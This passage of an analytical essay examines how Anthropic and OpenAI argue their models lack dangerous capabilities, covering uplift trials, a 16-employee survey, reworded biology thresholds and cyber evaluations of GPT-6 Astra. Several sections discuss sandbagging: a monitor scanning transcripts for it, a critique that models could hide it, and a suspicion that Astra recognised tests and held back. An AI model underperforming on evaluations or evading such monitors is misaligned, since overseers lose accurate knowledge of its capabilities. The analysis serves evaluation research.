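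Part of the evidence was the uplift trial in which people using the model would have had to score 125% to cause concern. People with Opus 4 scored 63% for their plans to acquire a biological weapon, about 2.5 times as much as people who had only the internet. The model failed by the trial's threshold, but if no model could have reached that threshold, Anthropic could learn nothing about Opus 4 from the failure and was right not to rely on it.

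Anthropic had therefore used its judgement to override Opus 4's failure on a proxy test. Readers can accept weaker evidence for that decision because it was cautious. But the release still depended on an inability argument, since Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 didn't need the stronger ASL-4 safeguards.

More than a year later, in the July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model had passed this threshold, which it calls CB-1. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having passed because it is more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already treated that way as a precaution. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't show how dangerous any of these models is.

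### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". To rule this out, Anthropic had a set of benchmark tasks with pass marks chosen in advance. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those marks, so the company no longer had a clear failure to cite as evidence that the model lacked the capability.

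The proxy had failed, but Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. It says this judgement rested mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future scaffolds.

Sixteen answers are enough to exclude some possibilities. If a quarter of Anthropic's staff had thought the model could do the job, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of 16 would have been

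$$0.75^{16} \approx 1\%$$

But the survey measured what employees believed, and they may have shared a mistake that asking a hundred of them wouldn't have corrected. They worked for the same company, probably used similar tools, and could talk to one another about the model.

This claim depends most on the premise about elicitation. Some of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with a sufficiently powerful scaffold and tools. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of Anthropic's standard one. So the employees' unanimous answer depended on their guess about which scaffolds would exist in the near future.

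A model could also have large effects without meeting the threshold as worded. If a model does 90% of an entry-level researcher's work and a person does the rest, the model hasn't fully automated the job, but one person might now do the work of ten. By July, Anthropic was also asking whether AI had dramatically accelerated its research. It concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed that threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers.

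An outside researcher had already criticised the survey Anthropic used for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic would clear the model if most respondents thought it couldn't replace a junior researcher and most thought it sped up their work less than threefold. With 16 respondents, Anthropic could clear the model even if seven said it could do a junior researcher's job. The critic thought that even a quarter of respondents saying so would be strong evidence that the model might have reached the threshold.

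The critic wanted Anthropic to lower that bar, publish the exact questions and survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two. Anthropic could also build harder proxy tests that models could once again fail, using tasks that take a person a week or two and that its junior researchers can do fairly reliably.

The critic still agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. The critic based this less on the system card than on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, and on the assumption that Opus 4.5 was a modest step up from earlier models. Another reader questioned that assumption because Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) than earlier Opus models. An argument that a model lacks a capability because it is similar to earlier models needs evidence about how the developer made it, which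 system cards seldom give in detail.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. He also doubted Anthropic's check for sandbagging, in which an AI model searched a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of it. Anthropic thought a sandbagging model would probably mention it at least once in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz replied that this would probably stop being true just when sandbagging became a serious problem.

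Mowshowitz was also sceptical of a test of whether Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Anthropic had limited confidence in the result because it had elicited so little from the model. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability even if they fail the test, because a model with harmful goals would have a reason to fail.

### Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 and the changed threshold

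Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Under an earlier wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable attackers make them. Under the wording in the Opus 5 card, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

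This change affects what a failed test can show. Suppose a model is good at analysis and troubleshooting but bad at coming up with new ideas. It could still significantly help a team that already has ideas, so failing a test of new ideas wouldn't put it below the old threshold. But it probably couldn't replace a specialist whose job includes coming up with them, so the same failure might put it below the new one. The new wording makes the necessity premise easier for Anthropic to defend, but the conclusion is less reassuring because a model below the threshold may still significantly help the team.

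In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Someone who read only that conclusion could easily think that Mythos 5 was no use to such actors.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. It found that the model was weak at strategic judgement and at producing expert-level ideas, and that its technical guidance was often overconfident or underconfident. These weaknesses are failures on a proxy, but people had to grade the work and decide whether the weaknesses would stop a well-resourced team, so the result also depended on their judgement.

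Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but thought the evidence depended too much on the opinions of a few people. Some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. If 30% of qualified experts would have found that help alarming, a random group of three would include none of them about 34% of the time. The reviewers also suspected the token budget for the RNA design task was too small, and noted that Anthropic seemed to have added no automated CB-2 tests since May.

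The reviewers were most concerned that nobody outside Anthropic appeared to have checked its conclusion before release. Anthropic had given outside groups a nearly final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Readers can't check the experts' reasons themselves, because publishing the details might help an attacker. The reviewers suggested that an outsider should see all the private evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

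Anthropic cleared Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5, which it had judged to be below the CB-2 threshold. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests of chemical and biological skills, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field, so it inferred that Opus 5 must also be below CB-2. The inference is sound if the ranking is right and Mythos 5 is below the threshold. But if experts underrated Mythos 5, Anthropic could be wrong about both models.

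### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

According to the summary in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

OpenAI could still rely on a failed test for GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. It reported that two versions, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and build parts of an exploit, but could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by themselves. It placed both below the Critical level.

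The word "hardened" limits that claim. In July 2026, models that OpenAI had not rated as Critical broke into Hugging Face. This is consistent with the finding about GPT-5.6 if Hugging Face's systems were less well protected than the test targets. But it shows that a model can be "below Critical" and still be able to break into a real company.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Help Net Security reported that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. OpenAI had nevertheless paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. As with Opus 4, the developer took precautions before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous, because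 the model had not failed tests convincingly enough to rule out the capability.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the harder tests that OpenAI then used to settle the question. A model might have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training, so OpenAI built a test from serious flaws that had only recently become public. While working on it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

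These results come close to meeting the definition of the Critical level directly, so OpenAI didn't have to argue that they were a proxy for something else. Readers would still want to know how much the experts contributed, because the definition requires the model to work with little or no guidance. They would also want to know how the protections on the browser and operating system compared with those that attackers face.

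OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer, while Anthropic had no definite answer about CB-1 after more than a year. The difference is probably due more to the subject than to the companies, because evaluators can safely attack a real browser on their own computer but have no equivalent test in biology.

Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra had the capability, it had to rely on safeguards to justify releasing the model. It planned to let a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and to widen access later for people defending systems.

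### GPT-6.2 Astra and conflicting tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High in AI self-improvement, the first of its public models to reach that level. OpenAI was therefore still arguing that neither model had Critical capability in biology.

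The evidence for that argument was mixed. SecureBio saw gains on some biology tests and losses on others. Sequitur Research found large improvements in how much of a simulated laboratory project Astra could carry out. Two experts in pandemic science, whose report Turner quotes, found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

OpenAI had not decided what result on Sequitur's test would be concerning, so no score counts as a failure and the test can't rule out a dangerous capability. The strongest sign of progress came from one of the tests by Sequitur and SecureBio, but OpenAI listed both companies' tests as additional assessments in the card and did not formally use them to judge the Critical level.

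The two experts gave short, open-ended prompts to a version of the model without refusals, imitating someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. Their verdict is decent evidence about how much the model could help such a person, but weaker evidence about how much it could help an expert who would question it in detail and correct its mistakes.

Mowshowitz suspects that Astra realised it was being tested and held back. OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz still doubts that the model belongs at the Critical level in biology, but he isn't confident. The results could also differ because the tests measured different skills, such as laboratory planning, factual knowledge and coming up with original ideas, which needn't improve together. Fine-tuning might help OpenAI tell the two explanations apart.

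Outside testers also had little time. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after it got access to the model, and its final report after 18 days. That is enough time for automated tests and conversations with experts, but not for anything like an eight-week laboratory trial.

### Anthropic's reasons for relying less on thresholds

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic repeats a warning from the Opus 4.5 card that confidently ruling out a model's having reached its capability thresholds "is becoming increasingly difficult". Models were scoring high on the tests Anthropic had built to rule this out, and parts of the thresholds were themselves uncertain or needed better methods of measurement.

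Anthropic therefore tried to make its decisions depend less on those answers. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, and to hold each report to the standard its policy required for models above the automated research threshold. Anthropic would then meet the stricter standard whether or not the 16 employees were right.

Anthropic gives a more general version of this reason in the Opus 5 card. If a model already has the safeguards it would need above a threshold, it matters less whether the model has crossed that threshold, and the card may discuss the question in less detail. Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because such trials are unlikely to change its assessment.

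Preparing safeguards early is sensible when tests can't show whether a model has a dangerous capability. But developers still need to know roughly how capable the model is to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get through. If each of the ten has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1. If a more capable model raises that chance to 20%, the expected number is 2, even though the safeguards still stop 99% of the people.

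The researcher who criticised the Opus 4.5 survey would accept Anthropic's position if the company stated it more frankly. Anthropic would have to say that thorough evaluation is too difficult, that it has more important work to do, that it is making its best guess, and that its tests no longer give outsiders much assurance.

By that standard, the Opus 4.5 card fell short on cybersecurity. The model had mostly reached the top of the tests, and Anthropic gave no threshold and no argument for its conclusion that the model posed no catastrophic cyber risk. On biology, the critic thought Anthropic relied mainly on a written uplift trial in which the model came extremely close to the limit, and wanted outsiders to review the tests. The critic blamed the weak evidence partly on Anthropic and partly on the difficulty of the problem, but thought Anthropic probably still did better than other companies.

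### The prediction of early 2025

Early in 2025, some people predicted that inability arguments would soon fail, and developers were issuing similar warnings about their own models. That February, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

Judging by the developers' own decisions, both warnings came true within months. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 in May. OpenAI treated first ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. The prediction was less accurate in other areas.

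| Capability | Position by November 2026 | Had the inability argument failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI had both treated their leading models as capable of it since 2025 | Yes |
| Attacking well-protected computer systems | OpenAI had ruled it in for GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for OpenAI's best models |
| Automating AI research | OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High; Anthropic had placed Opus 5 below its own threshold in July | Partly, and the two thresholds differ |
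| Replacing the experts needed for novel biological weapons | Anthropic had placed Opus 5 below CB-2; OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical | No, but the arguments relied heavily on expert judgement |

So the prediction was right about the thresholds that most concerned people at the time. But developers kept making inability arguments, now about more demanding thresholds and less capable models. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol below High in self-improvement on the same day it rated Astra High.

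An inability argument can also fail even though its conclusion is true. In 2025, developers stopped claiming that their models couldn't help novices make biological weapons. But the laboratory trial with that year's models didn't disprove the claim, and it was too small to confirm it.

OpenAI has started to prepare for a time when another of these claims of inability no longer holds. Mowshowitz quotes its plan to develop four detailed scenarios of biological misuse and use them to design safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level.
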